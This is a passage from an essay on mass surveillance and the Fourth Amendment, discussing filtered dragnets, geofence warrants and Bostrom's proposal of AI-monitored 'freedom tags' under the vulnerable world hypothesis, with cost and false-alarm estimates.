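*Filtered Dragnets and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment* (2024) argues that outright bans would be irresponsible. A filtered dragnet starts from the details of a crime, searches everyone's data automatically and reveals nothing to the police until one person very probably matches. It also withholds details about that person that are unrelated to the crime. Such a search could solve more crimes and intrude on fewer people, because it would rule out innocent people before a detective looked at them. The geofence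 search in *Chatrie* didn't meet this standard, because Google gave the police the movements of 19 phone users before any of them was a likely suspect.

But the article also argues that filtered dragnets would be dangerous if they worked perfectly, because American criminal law is so broad that nearly everyone breaks some part of it. If the police can detect every offence and choose which to punish, everyone depends on their mercy. Hartzog and colleagues would deliberately keep enforcement imperfect because the laws are too broad to enforce fully. The article instead proposes letting the police detect nearly everything, provided that courts limit imprisonment to seriously wrong conduct and make the police enforce the law evenly.

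That would be better for victims of violent crime, who gain nothing from inefficient policing. But it requires courts to strike down many criminal laws and sentences at about the same time as detection improves, and the article calls its own agenda "almost embarrassingly" ambitious. Police forces can buy the software long before the courts could do this. Until the laws change, limits on searching are the safer choice for minor offences, but there is a good case for allowing more searches when someone has been killed or kidnapped.

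### A camera around every neck

The most radical argument against limits on surveillance draws on the vulnerable world hypothesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in 2019. It holds that some future invention could devastate civilisation unless governments became much better at preventing its misuse. Suppose someone discovers an easy way to destroy a city with materials that anyone can buy. If even one person in a million wanted to do it and no punishment could deter them, the world would contain about 8,200 potential attackers, and the police would have to stop almost all of them before they acted.

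Bostrom imagines that everyone wears a "freedom tag", a device around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI examines the recordings as they arrive and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that at around $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1% of global economic output. He thinks that at that price it might even save money by reducing ordinary crime.

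The $140 figure is an illustration, but current prices are not far above it. Under Patel's assumptions, analysing one frame from one camera every ten seconds costs $315 a year. Transcribing four hours of speech a day with Groq's hosted version of Whisper would add $58. A tenfold fall in prices would reduce the total from $373 to about $37, excluding the cost of tags, mobile data and officers.

The errors would be harder to deal with. If the system wrongly flagged 0.1% of people, that would be 8.2 million innocent people, or 1,000 for every potential attacker. Bostrom suspects that after losing a few great cities, the public would accept locking up 100 innocent people for each real plotter. He may be right, but even that ratio would require a false alarm rate of one in 10,000.

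The argument succeeds only if such an invention is possible and governments could not control it in some other way. If it needed a rare material or a specialised laboratory, they could watch the material or the laboratory and leave most people alone. Bostrom rules this out in his hardest case by assuming that the ingredients are everywhere. Anyone who accepts that assumption has to admit that protecting privacy might lead to millions of deaths, and that a warrant requirement would be a poor answer to that danger.

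Bostrom doesn't say that governments should build the system now, or judge whether its benefits would outweigh its harms. He acknowledges that it could protect despots from rebellion and help an intolerant majority impose its views. But he doubts that states could act quickly once the danger became clear, since decades of fear during the Cold War produced only limited nuclear disarmament. That is a reason to prepare, but a system built in advance would give its operators power over everyone before the feared invention appeared, if it ever did. His argument supports only the power to stop acts that nearly everyone condemns, but the cameras would also record people planning a strike, and a government could search for them by changing the software's instructions.
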